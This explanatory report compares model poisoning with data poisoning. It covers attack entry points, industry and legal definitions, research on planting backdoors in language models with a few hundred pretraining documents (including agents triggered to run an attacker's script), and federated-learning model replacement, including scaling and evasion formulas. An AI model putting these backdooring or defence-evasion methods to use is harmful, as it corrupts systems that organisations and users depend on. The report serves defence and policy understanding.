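# Model poisoning: how AI models are corrupted through parameters, architecture, software and suppliers, and how this differs from data poisoning

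## What model poisoning is, and where an attacker can enter

Model poisoning means deliberately corrupting an artificial intelligence (AI) model through its parameters, architecture or software, or supplying a model that is already corrupt. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of operations that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. An attacker may want to ruin the model's answers generally, or to plant one behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives an input the attacker has chosen. Data poisoning, the better-known attack, can produce the same results, but it works only through the examples the model learns from.

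The attack matters because many organisations run models they did not make. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers of generative AI commonly build on third-party models, and that an attacker can exploit this by offering a maliciously designed one. RAND, a US research organisation, rates such attacks as moderately difficult in *Model Manipulation*, but says they have become easier with the growth of open-source model repositories, where users often cannot verify a model's origin.

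### How a model is made and run

Suppose a bank wants a program to approve or refuse loans. Its engineers choose a formula, score = a × income + b × debt + c, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars. The program approves a loan when the score is above zero. The formula is the architecture, and a, b and c are the parameters. At first, nobody knows what values the parameters should have.

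Training sets the values of a, b and c. The training program starts from some values, perhaps random ones, and applies the formula to past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. It measures how wrong the answers are, shifts a, b and c slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Suppose it ends at a = 2, b = −3 and c = −10. An applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 20 then scores 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 and gets the loan. If the same applicant had debts of 40, the score would be −30 and the bank would refuse the loan.

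A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with simple non-linear steps in between. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters. Two lines describe the loan formula and the language model alike:

> parameters = Train(architecture, data, training code, starting parameters)
>
> output = Run(architecture, parameters, accompanying files, software and hardware, input)

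Training can start from random parameters or from a pretrained model, meaning one that somebody else has already trained. Training a pretrained model further on new data is called fine-tuning. A model may also need accompanying files, which are easy to overlook. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists tokenizers, vocabulary files, configuration files and inference code among them. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, so changing it alters what the whole network receives. Training also uses random numbers, for example to order the examples, and their source counts here as part of the training code.

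Every argument in the two lines is a point of entry.

| Argument | In the loan example | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past loans and their outcomes | Add false records |
| Training code | The program that adjusts a, b and c | Alter a library or the source of random numbers |
| Starting parameters | An older model's a, b and c | Offer the bank a corrupt pretrained model |
| Architecture | The formula | Add a branch that approves one particular loan amount |
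| Parameters | The finished a, b and c, in a file | Edit the file |
| Accompanying files | A note that income is in thousands | Change the unit to hundreds, so that income counts tenfold |
| Software and hardware | The program and machine that compute the score | Corrupt the program that converts or runs the model |
| Input | The application form | Craft an application that exploits a weak spot |

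In the loan formula, an attacker who changes b from −3 to 3 in the finished parameter file makes debt count in the applicant's favour without touching the bank's records. The applicant with debts of 40 now scores 210. An attacker who can only add records must add enough false records of heavily indebted people who repaid to make training produce a positive b. The second attacker needs less access but has less control over the result, because the bank's genuine records push b towards a negative value.

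Train returns the parameters in the first line, and Run takes them as input in the second. In between, they are stored in a file on a disk or a download site, and an attacker who can write to that file can change them without controlling anything else in the first line. The architecture appears in both lines, so an attacker can alter it before or after training. One organisation's finished parameters can also become the next one's starting parameters, and any corruption in them can be passed on. How far it spreads depends on what each recipient does to the model before passing it on.

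Vassilev and colleagues likewise classify attackers of predictive models by what they control. They list six capabilities, four of which are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the finished model. The other two are query access, which means sending inputs and reading the answers, and a restriction under which the attacker cannot choose the labels on training examples. They count the random number generator and third-party libraries, many of them open source, as source code. In practice, one capability often gives an attacker others. Training code reads the data and writes the parameters, so an attacker who controls the code can usually corrupt both.

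### Backdoors, and how to measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, word or condition. Suppose the bank has replaced its formula, whose three numbers left no room for exceptions, with a neural network that has enough parameters to hold them. An attacker has poisoned the network so that it approves any application for exactly $7,013, and that amount is the trigger.

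Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. When the bank tests the poisoned network on 1,000 past applications, the network gets 897 right, a clean accuracy of 89.7%. An unpoisoned network would have got 900 right, or 90%.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure it, someone who knows the trigger takes 200 applications that the bank should refuse and changes the amount on each to $7,013. The poisoned network approves 194 of them, so the attack success rate is 97%. The test uses only applications that deserve refusal because the network would approve many of the others even without the trigger. Running the same 200 through an unpoisoned network gives a baseline. If that network approves 10 of them, the baseline is 5% and the attacker's gain is 92 percentage points.

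The bank sees only the first figure. With 1,000 test cases, the sampling error is about one percentage point (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095), three times the 0.3-point drop caused by the poisoning. The bank also has no unpoisoned copy of the network for comparison, and its test cases will contain the trigger only by accident. This is even less likely with a language model. A three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is one of 125 trillion possibilities, so if only the exact phrase works, nobody will find it by typing at random. According to OWASP, backdoors are also hard to find because a model contains no code that a reviewer could search for the hidden rule, and people can't interpret its parameters by looking at them.

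Vassilev and colleagues identify BadNets (2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its trigger was a small patch on an image, which made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, or spread the trigger over the whole image. According to the NIST glossary, a trigger must also be rare in normal operation. A common trigger would activate the backdoor on ordinary inputs, which would lower the model's clean accuracy and expose the attack.

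Poisoning can also reduce a model's accuracy in general. If the poisoned network had got only 700 of the 1,000 applications right, the bank's routine test would have exposed it. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability and say that standard performance figures usually reveal it. OWASP calls it sabotage and also considers it relatively easy to detect. Targeted poisoning, as the NIST taxonomy defines it, falls between a backdoor and an availability attack. It changes the answer on a few particular inputs and needs no trigger, so the bank's network might approve one named applicant and otherwise behave normally. The terms vary between sources. OWASP also uses "targeted" for backdoors, and it uses "Trojan" as another name for a backdoor attack, while in the NIST glossary "Trojan" can also mean the trigger.

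An adversarial input, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. Under the unpoisoned loan formula, an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 31 scores 100 − 93 − 10 = −3 and is refused. If the applicant falsely reports an income of 52, the score rises to 1 and the loan is approved. The applicant has exploited a weakness the formula already had. Real adversarial inputs do the same to networks with millions of parameters, often through changes to an image too slight for a person to notice. One way to tell the two attacks apart is to ask whether they would still work on a clean copy of the model. A clean copy would correctly refuse the loan for $7,013, but it would still approve the applicant with the inflated income, because that attack targets a weakness in the clean model.

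A backdoor therefore takes more work, because the attacker has to corrupt the model first and then get the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That is true of the usual backdoor, which is planted by poisoning data, but an attacker who edits the parameters doesn't need the training data, and a trigger such as a date will appear in inputs without the attacker putting it there.

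Documents that a model looks up while it is running are harder to classify. An attacker who plants a false document in a company's search index can change the answers of a chatbot that searches that index. OWASP and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from the European standards bodies dated May 2026, both count this as data poisoning. But in the scheme above, the document is part of the input to Run. The parameters don't change, and deleting the document ends the effect.

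### How the term is used

Published definitions of model poisoning overlap but differ. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which the adversary "controls the model and its parameters", whereas in data poisoning the adversary controls part of the training data. They name two main settings, federated learning and the supply chain. In federated learning, many participants send parameter updates, not data, to a server that combines them, and a malicious participant can send a harmful update. In the supply chain, a supplier of model technology may add malicious code to the model.

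That definition is fairly narrow, and some attacks fit it awkwardly. NIST's taxonomy puts architectural backdoors, which are malicious changes to a model's structure, under a separate heading for backdoor poisoning rather than under model poisoning. Yet they have little in common with doctored training data, since according to the taxonomy they require access to the model's design or training environment. The taxonomy does list a supply-chain attack on the randomness used in training under model poisoning, although control of source code is a separate capability from control of the model. The headings overlap because "backdoor" names the result of an attack, while "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" name methods, and several methods can produce a backdoor.

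European law has a different emphasis. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, and model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". In the scheme above, that wording points to the starting parameters. Read literally, it fits poorly when a company downloads a finished model and runs it without doing any training itself.

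Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the term more generally, as manipulation of the trained model. They also regard the Act's list of attacks as non-exhaustive, and on that reading the provision can cover attacks that don't match its wording. The CEN-CENELEC draft, written to support the same paragraph, defines model poisoning more broadly still. Its scope clause repeats the phrase about pretrained components, but its definition covers parameters, architectures and training processes as well, and gives "model manipulation" as a synonym. The committees released the draft for comment, so the wording may change.

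OWASP publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition covers both attacks under one heading, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. The entry opens by defining only data poisoning and is mostly about data. It mentions shared models chiefly as carriers of further risks, such as files that run harmful code when someone loads them. OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the new edition keeps the joint heading and now places it directly after supply-chain risks.

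The separate OWASP guide to development-time threats uses "broad model poisoning" as an umbrella term for data poisoning, tampering with parameters or other elements in the development environment, and the use of a supplied model that an attacker has manipulated. This guide therefore classifies data poisoning as a type of model poisoning, while another OWASP text lists the two as separate categories.

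The US non-profit MITRE keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its broadest term for tampering with a model is *Manipulate AI Model*, which covers changed weights, a changed architecture and embedded malware. Within that, *Poison AI Model* covers any route to altered weights, whether the attacker edits them directly, trains on poisoned data, fine-tunes the model further or interferes with training in some other way. *Modify AI Model Architecture* is a separate entry at the same level. In one example, the attacker inserts a second network into the computational graph, which is the architecture written out as a list of operations that software can execute. That network can change the output for certain inputs and so acts as a backdoor.

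RAND also prefers "model manipulation". Its definition covers an attacker who alters, replaces or steals a pretrained model and embeds malicious functionality in the weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. Entry points include compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampering while engineers build or package the model. Of these definitions, it comes closest to covering every entry point in the two lines, but its inclusion of theft is a poor fit because copying a model harms its owner without changing how the model behaves.

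### One attack, two names

Even with perfect agreement on definitions, one difficulty would remain. Suppose a supplier adds corrupt examples to its own training data, trains a model on them and sells the result to a bank, which fine-tunes it on clean data. Written out, the two steps are:

> supplier's parameters = Train(architecture, *poisoned data*, training code, random numbers)
>
> bank's parameters = Train(architecture, clean data, training code, *supplier's parameters*)

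The corruption enters through the data in the first step and through the starting parameters in the second, where the data are clean. An investigator at the supplier would correctly report data poisoning, and one at the bank would correctly report a poisoned model. OWASP's guide has a similar overlap. Its forms of data poisoning include a supplier delivering a model trained on data that were changed there, but the same delivery also fits its category for supplied models that an attacker has manipulated.

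An honest supplier can pass on a poisoned model without knowing it. If it trains on public web pages that an outsider has tampered with, the bank may receive the same corrupted file that a malicious supplier would have sent.

The choice of name matters in practice because defences depend on what the defender holds. A supplier can search its training examples for anomalies before it trains, but the bank has only a file of numbers. OWASP points out that quality control on data cannot work retroactively on a model that is already trained. The bank also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to clean the model, since Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through fine-tuning and even safety training.

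Federated learning has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. A participant can alter its local examples and compute its update from them as usual, or ignore them and make up an update that suits its purpose. The server receives a list of numbers in both cases and cannot directly tell which happened.

From here on, data poisoning means corrupting a model by inserting or altering examples in its training data. Model poisoning means corrupting it through its parameters, architecture or software, or supplying it already corrupted. A poisoned model is any model that carries behaviour an attacker chose, however it was corrupted. A case that fits both definitions counts as data poisoning if the victim trained on the bad examples, and as model poisoning if the victim received a model that was already corrupted, even if bad examples corrupted it earlier in the supply chain. This definition of model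 poisoning is broader than NIST's, because it includes architecture and training code, and narrower than OWASP's umbrella term, which also covers data poisoning.

Malware in a model file is a borderline case of model poisoning. Code that runs when someone loads the file may steal passwords without affecting the model's answers. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking if it would disappear were the model replaced by a system with hand-written rules. A backdoor in the parameters would disappear, but a malicious file that takes over the computer arguably would not, since ordinary programs can carry the same kind of code. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to the taxonomies of conventional cybersecurity, while MITRE includes embedded malware under manipulation of the model. This report counts such files among the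 routes for model poisoning because code that runs with access to the model can rewrite its parameters or change its answers before they reach the user.

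## The case for comparison: poisoning a language model with 250 documents

An attacker who poisons data may need only the ability to publish text online, so this route is a useful baseline for the others. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text is needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they planted a backdoor in language models of four sizes with 250 documents each, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

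### How training turns examples into a backdoor

The technique goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images and added a bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the ordinary images are always dark. They then changed the labels on the copies, for example from 1 to 5, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. For all 90 pairs of true and false labels, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of images with the pixel. Its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

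The loan formula can show why training has this effect. Add a fourth parameter, w, and a signal t that equals 1 when the loan amount is exactly $7,013 and 0 otherwise:

> score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 + w × t

Suppose the program turns the score into a probability of approval, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and that w starts at zero. After each record, training adjusts w:

> change in w = learning rate × (y − p) × t

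Here y is 1 for a record labelled "approve" and 0 for one labelled "refuse". The learning rate sets the size of the steps. On an ordinary record, t is 0, so w does not change.

The attacker adds records for an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 31, who scores −3. Each record has the amount $7,013 and the label "approve". At first p is about 0.05, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first record raises w by 0.095. Later records raise w by less because the error shrinks. After about 40 records, w reaches 3 and the score crosses zero. The attacker needs the same number of records whether the bank has a thousand ordinary records or a million, because the ordinary records don't change w. The poisoned records also change the other three parameters, but the genuine records counteract those changes.

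A real network has no ready-made t, so its layers have to learn to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such detectors. Some filters in the first layer of a digit network responded specifically to the trigger, and a traffic-sign network had neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The traffic-sign networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small added image as speed-limit signs. One of them also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. Unlike w, these detectors share parameters with the rest of the network, so training on clean examples can weaken them.

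The attacker in *BadNets* is a company that a customer pays to train a network. It has more power than someone who can only supply data, because it may also change the learning rate or even set the parameters by hand. In some of the digit experiments, the researchers had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked. The customer receives a finished model, so this counts as model poisoning under the definition above.

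### The 250-document experiment

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could change only the training data. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it learns from these documents to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, whereas many other backdoors show up only after further training.

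The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The team trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio thought to make the best use of a given amount of computing. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents supplied about 420,000, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times higher. The team also tried 100 and 500 documents, and trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

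They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely options. They compared what each model wrote after 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 never succeeded. In Anthropic's published charts, the backdoor appears as a rise in perplexity that began about a quarter of the way through training in the 500-document runs, and about halfway through or later in the 250-document runs. In both cases the models had by then read somewhere between 100 and 190 poisoned documents. The final increase with 250 documents still varied by model size, reaching about 240 in the smallest model and 400 or more in the two largest.

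The count also mattered more than the share in other settings. The team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. They then planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Each time, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. The formula they fitted to these results is

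> attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n. Solving it for a success rate of 80% shows that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples.

### Where 250 documents may not be enough

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors survive the realistic post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their own small test suggests that some would not. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate fell to almost zero, and about 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate below 30%. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have suitable examples. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern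 holds for larger models, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a group that included two of the same researchers, tested a more dangerous behaviour. The group pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on the target's own machine without the attacker putting it there.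 After all the clean training, the agent with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

So clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable in this test. However, the 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. At the full 0.1%, the same trigger had worked on 20% of prompts in a comparable run. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for their backdoor, which suggests that the number required depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. The experiment can't show whether the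 number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for this kind of backdoor, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

Fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) raise a different doubt. The model Qwen3-8B learned to answer a person named Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. This minimum appeared to depend on the batch size, the number of examples processed before each update. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. But some clean data was necessary, since even 100,000 poisoned examples alone had a success rate of at most 4%. One poisoned example per batch cannot be a general threshold, because Souly and colleagues successfully poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a batch size of one. In their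 largest dataset, fewer than one batch in a thousand contained poison.

The count rule applies to backdoors but not to attacks on a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. The difference may arise because genuine records constrain the ordinary parameters but not w, as in the loan formula.

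### What this attacker controls

Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who can add documents to the pretraining data but cannot read or change the model's parameters. The attacker also knows nothing about the architecture, the tokenizer, the rest of the data, the training settings or how the developer will deploy the model.

An outside attacker also doesn't choose the learning rate or the order of the training data, and may never learn what they were. Both affect how well the attack works. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

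An attacker can't be sure of getting the documents into the training set, and Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined whether text that outsiders add to other people's web pages remains after crawling, extraction and filtering. According to Hu and colleagues, it found that such text can get through realistic versions of that process.

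The real-world poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list all worked through data. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down within a day because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, which led to its misclassification. All three systems kept learning from new input after their release, so attackers could supply training data by using them. Vassilev and colleagues mention no secret trigger in any of these cases. The cases show that outsiders can corrupt a model through its data, but they are not examples of the attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

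### Defences that act on the data

Anthropic calls data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to its documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The developer can filter the dataset, but when a small number of documents is enough to poison a model, the filter can miss very few. Suppose 100 documents are harmless and 250 are enough. A filter that catches 60% of the poison stops an attacker who submits 250 documents, but it must catch 96% to stop one who submits 2,500. Poisoned documents can also look ordinary. Hu and colleagues had most success with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a software change note, which had a 92.7% success rate. Sample conversations that acted out the behaviour, which are easier to recognise, had a 3.2% success rate.

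Other methods look for examples that have unusual effects on the model during training. One, described by Vassilev and colleagues, drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy. This can stop attacks that degrade the model's overall performance, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged on inputs without the trigger. Another groups examples by the activity they produce inside the network, in the hope that the poisoned ones form a separate cluster. Such methods work better when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data, and here it makes up only 0.00016%.

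Hashes can reveal tampering between a dataset's publication and its use. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of captioned images, this way. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when a file changes. If the publisher releases a hash for each item, anyone who downloads the item can check that it hasn't changed. An item that was already poisoned when the publisher collected it will pass the check.

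Certified training offers a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of poisoned records. In one version, the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 1,000 models, and 700 vote to refuse a loan while 300 vote to approve it. One added record can affect only the model whose part it falls into, so an attacker needs at least 200 records to produce a tie. But the guarantee would not cover 250 records, and each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. For a large language model, that would probably reduce quality far too much.

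All of these defences need the training data or control over training, and the bank that buys a finished model has neither. If the supplier publishes hashes of its dataset, the bank can confirm that the dataset is unchanged, but not that the model was trained on it. The bank cannot add certified training afterwards, because the guarantee depends on how the supplier divided the data before training. Even perfect filtering of the data would not reveal edits made to the parameter file after training.

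## Malicious updates in federated learning

In federated learning, nobody can filter the training data centrally, because the data never leave the participants' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for training models on private data on people's phones. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word, and the bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

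*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studied what a participant can do by sending malicious updates. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied the same question a few months later. Both papers called the attack model poisoning, and NIST still uses that term.

### A round of federated averaging

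The server holds the global parameters, G. In each round it picks some of the n participants at random and sends them G. Participant i trains on its own data, arrives at local parameters Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − G, which is its update. The server then combines the updates:

> new G = G + (η / n) × sum of all (Lᵢ − G)

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model G moves in each round. With 100 participants and η = 1, the server adds a hundredth of each update to G. Participants have different data, so their updates partly point in different directions. Late in training, the updates mostly cancel out and G barely moves.

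### Model replacement

Suppose one global parameter is 0.50 and an attacker wants it to be 0.80. If the attacker simply submits 0.80, its update is 0.30, and the server moves the parameter to 0.503. Honest participants will soon undo so small a change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead solved the averaging formula for the value that the attacker should submit. If X is the desired value and the other updates are near zero, the answer is

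> submission = (n / η) × (X − G) + G

In the example, this gives 100 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 30.5. The server subtracts 0.50, divides the remaining 30 by 100 and adds the result to 0.50, which makes 0.80. If the other updates add up to 0.4 instead of zero, the parameter ends at 0.804, close to the target. An attacker who does this for every parameter replaces the whole global model with its own in one round.

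The attacker receives G from the server. It may not know n or η, but it can raise the scaling factor from round to round and test whether the backdoor has appeared in the global model. It also needs a model X that performs the normal task well and contains the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made X by training G on batches that mixed ordinary and backdoor examples, using a low learning rate, which kept X close to G.

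### How many participants the attacker needs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as one participant, trained a model to predict the next word. The attacker wanted it to finish particular sentences with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Neither backdoor requires anyone to tamper with the input later, because an ordinary photograph or sentence triggers it.

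One malicious submission in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. When the same participant only poisoned its local data, the attack failed. The planted backdoors faded at very different speeds as honest participants continued training, but even a weak one in the word model worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted when the model was nearly finished lasted much longer than early ones. Those triggered by common sentences faded faster than those triggered by rare ones, probably because honest users' own text contained the common sentences.

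An attacker who controls several participants has more chances of selection. In the word-prediction task, model replacement needed 8 of about 80,000 participants, or 0.01%, for an average success rate of 50%. For data poisoning, the paper's introduction gives 400 participants, but its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or about 250 times fewer participants. In the image task, model replacement with 1% of participants matched data poisoning with 20%.

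Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar gap on a smaller scale. One attacker among ten participants multiplied its update by ten, and within a few rounds the global model confidently classified a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Mislabelled data did not have this effect, even when the attacker had about as many mislabelled examples as there were examples in a participant's whole dataset. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this version of the attack works only if the attacker takes part in every round.

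### Why controlling the update is stronger than controlling the data

If an attacker can only poison a phone's data, the phone's own software still computes the update. That update is roughly normal in size, and the server shrinks its effect by averaging it with updates from other phones. An attacker who controls the software can train on the same bad data and then multiply the update by 100, so this attacker can do everything the data poisoner can and more.

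Some updates are also impossible to produce with data. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1. Training computes updates from slopes, so no choice of data can make it use a slope of 5 there, but a participant that writes its own update can use any value.

Direct control also helps with concealment. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training objective:

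> objective = α × (error on the ordinary and backdoor tasks) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the model looks)

An attacker who knows the server's checks can use training to search for parameters that contain the backdoor and also pass those checks. To do this, the attacker must break into the device's software and stay there, whereas a data poisoner may only need to type misleading text. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that data poisoners could realistically reach about ten times as many devices.

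### Clipping and robust aggregation

An update of 30 stands out when honest ones are close to zero. The simplest countermeasure, norm clipping, limits the overall length of each update, treated as a vector, to a maximum M:

> clipped update = update / max(1, length of update / M)

If M is 1 in the one-parameter example, the server shrinks the attacker's 30 to 1, and the global value rises only to 0.51. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping on a digit classifier with 3,383 users, 30 of them selected per round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped a backdoor attacker who took part in every round, while barely reducing accuracy. Limits of 5 and 10 did not stop the attacker, though adding a little random noise helped at 5. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word model, limits and noise strong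 enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The right limit depends on the task, and neither group offers a general rule for choosing it.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values cannot dominate. If nine participants submit values near 0.50 and the attacker submits 30.5, the median is still about 0.50. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of several rules without any attack, using an image classifier trained by 1,000 participants with differing data:

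| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Averages all updates | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | Shortens long updates, then averages | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, then averages | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages a set of updates that lie close to others | 86.2% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 84.2% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 46.9% |

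Aggregation rules that discard outlying updates also discard what the model could learn from participants with unusual data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model, switching to the median reduced accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. Krum and Multi-Krum also compare every pair of updates, so doubling the number of participants in a round quadruples the computation.

These rules also have gaps that an informed attacker can use. Honest updates are widely scattered, so Krum may well select a backdoored model that is very close to the global model G. Krum doesn't average, so the attacker doesn't need to scale up its update. Bhagoji and colleagues got targeted attacks past both Krum and the median.

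Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues in *Attack of the Tails*. Sun's group had let honest users hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, which helped to repair the model. Wang and colleagues therefore chose inputs that honest users rarely have, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the backdoored model labelled as trucks. Their attacker also kept its model within a fixed distance of G throughout training, so clipping removed little. When 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious, these backdoors survived clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. Attempts to filter out the attackers also excluded honest users with unusual data.

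Protecting participants' privacy can make malicious updates harder to defend against. An update can reveal a participant's data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server then can't compute a median or compare one update with another. Clipping could still work if each participant proved that its update was short enough, but Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

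### The dispute over realistic numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that much of this research assumes an implausibly powerful attacker. Many experiments let the attacker control up to 25% of participants, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Even 0.01% of Gboard's users is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per device, that would cost $2.5 million, not including the cost of engineers or of avoiding detection. They add that someone with such access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

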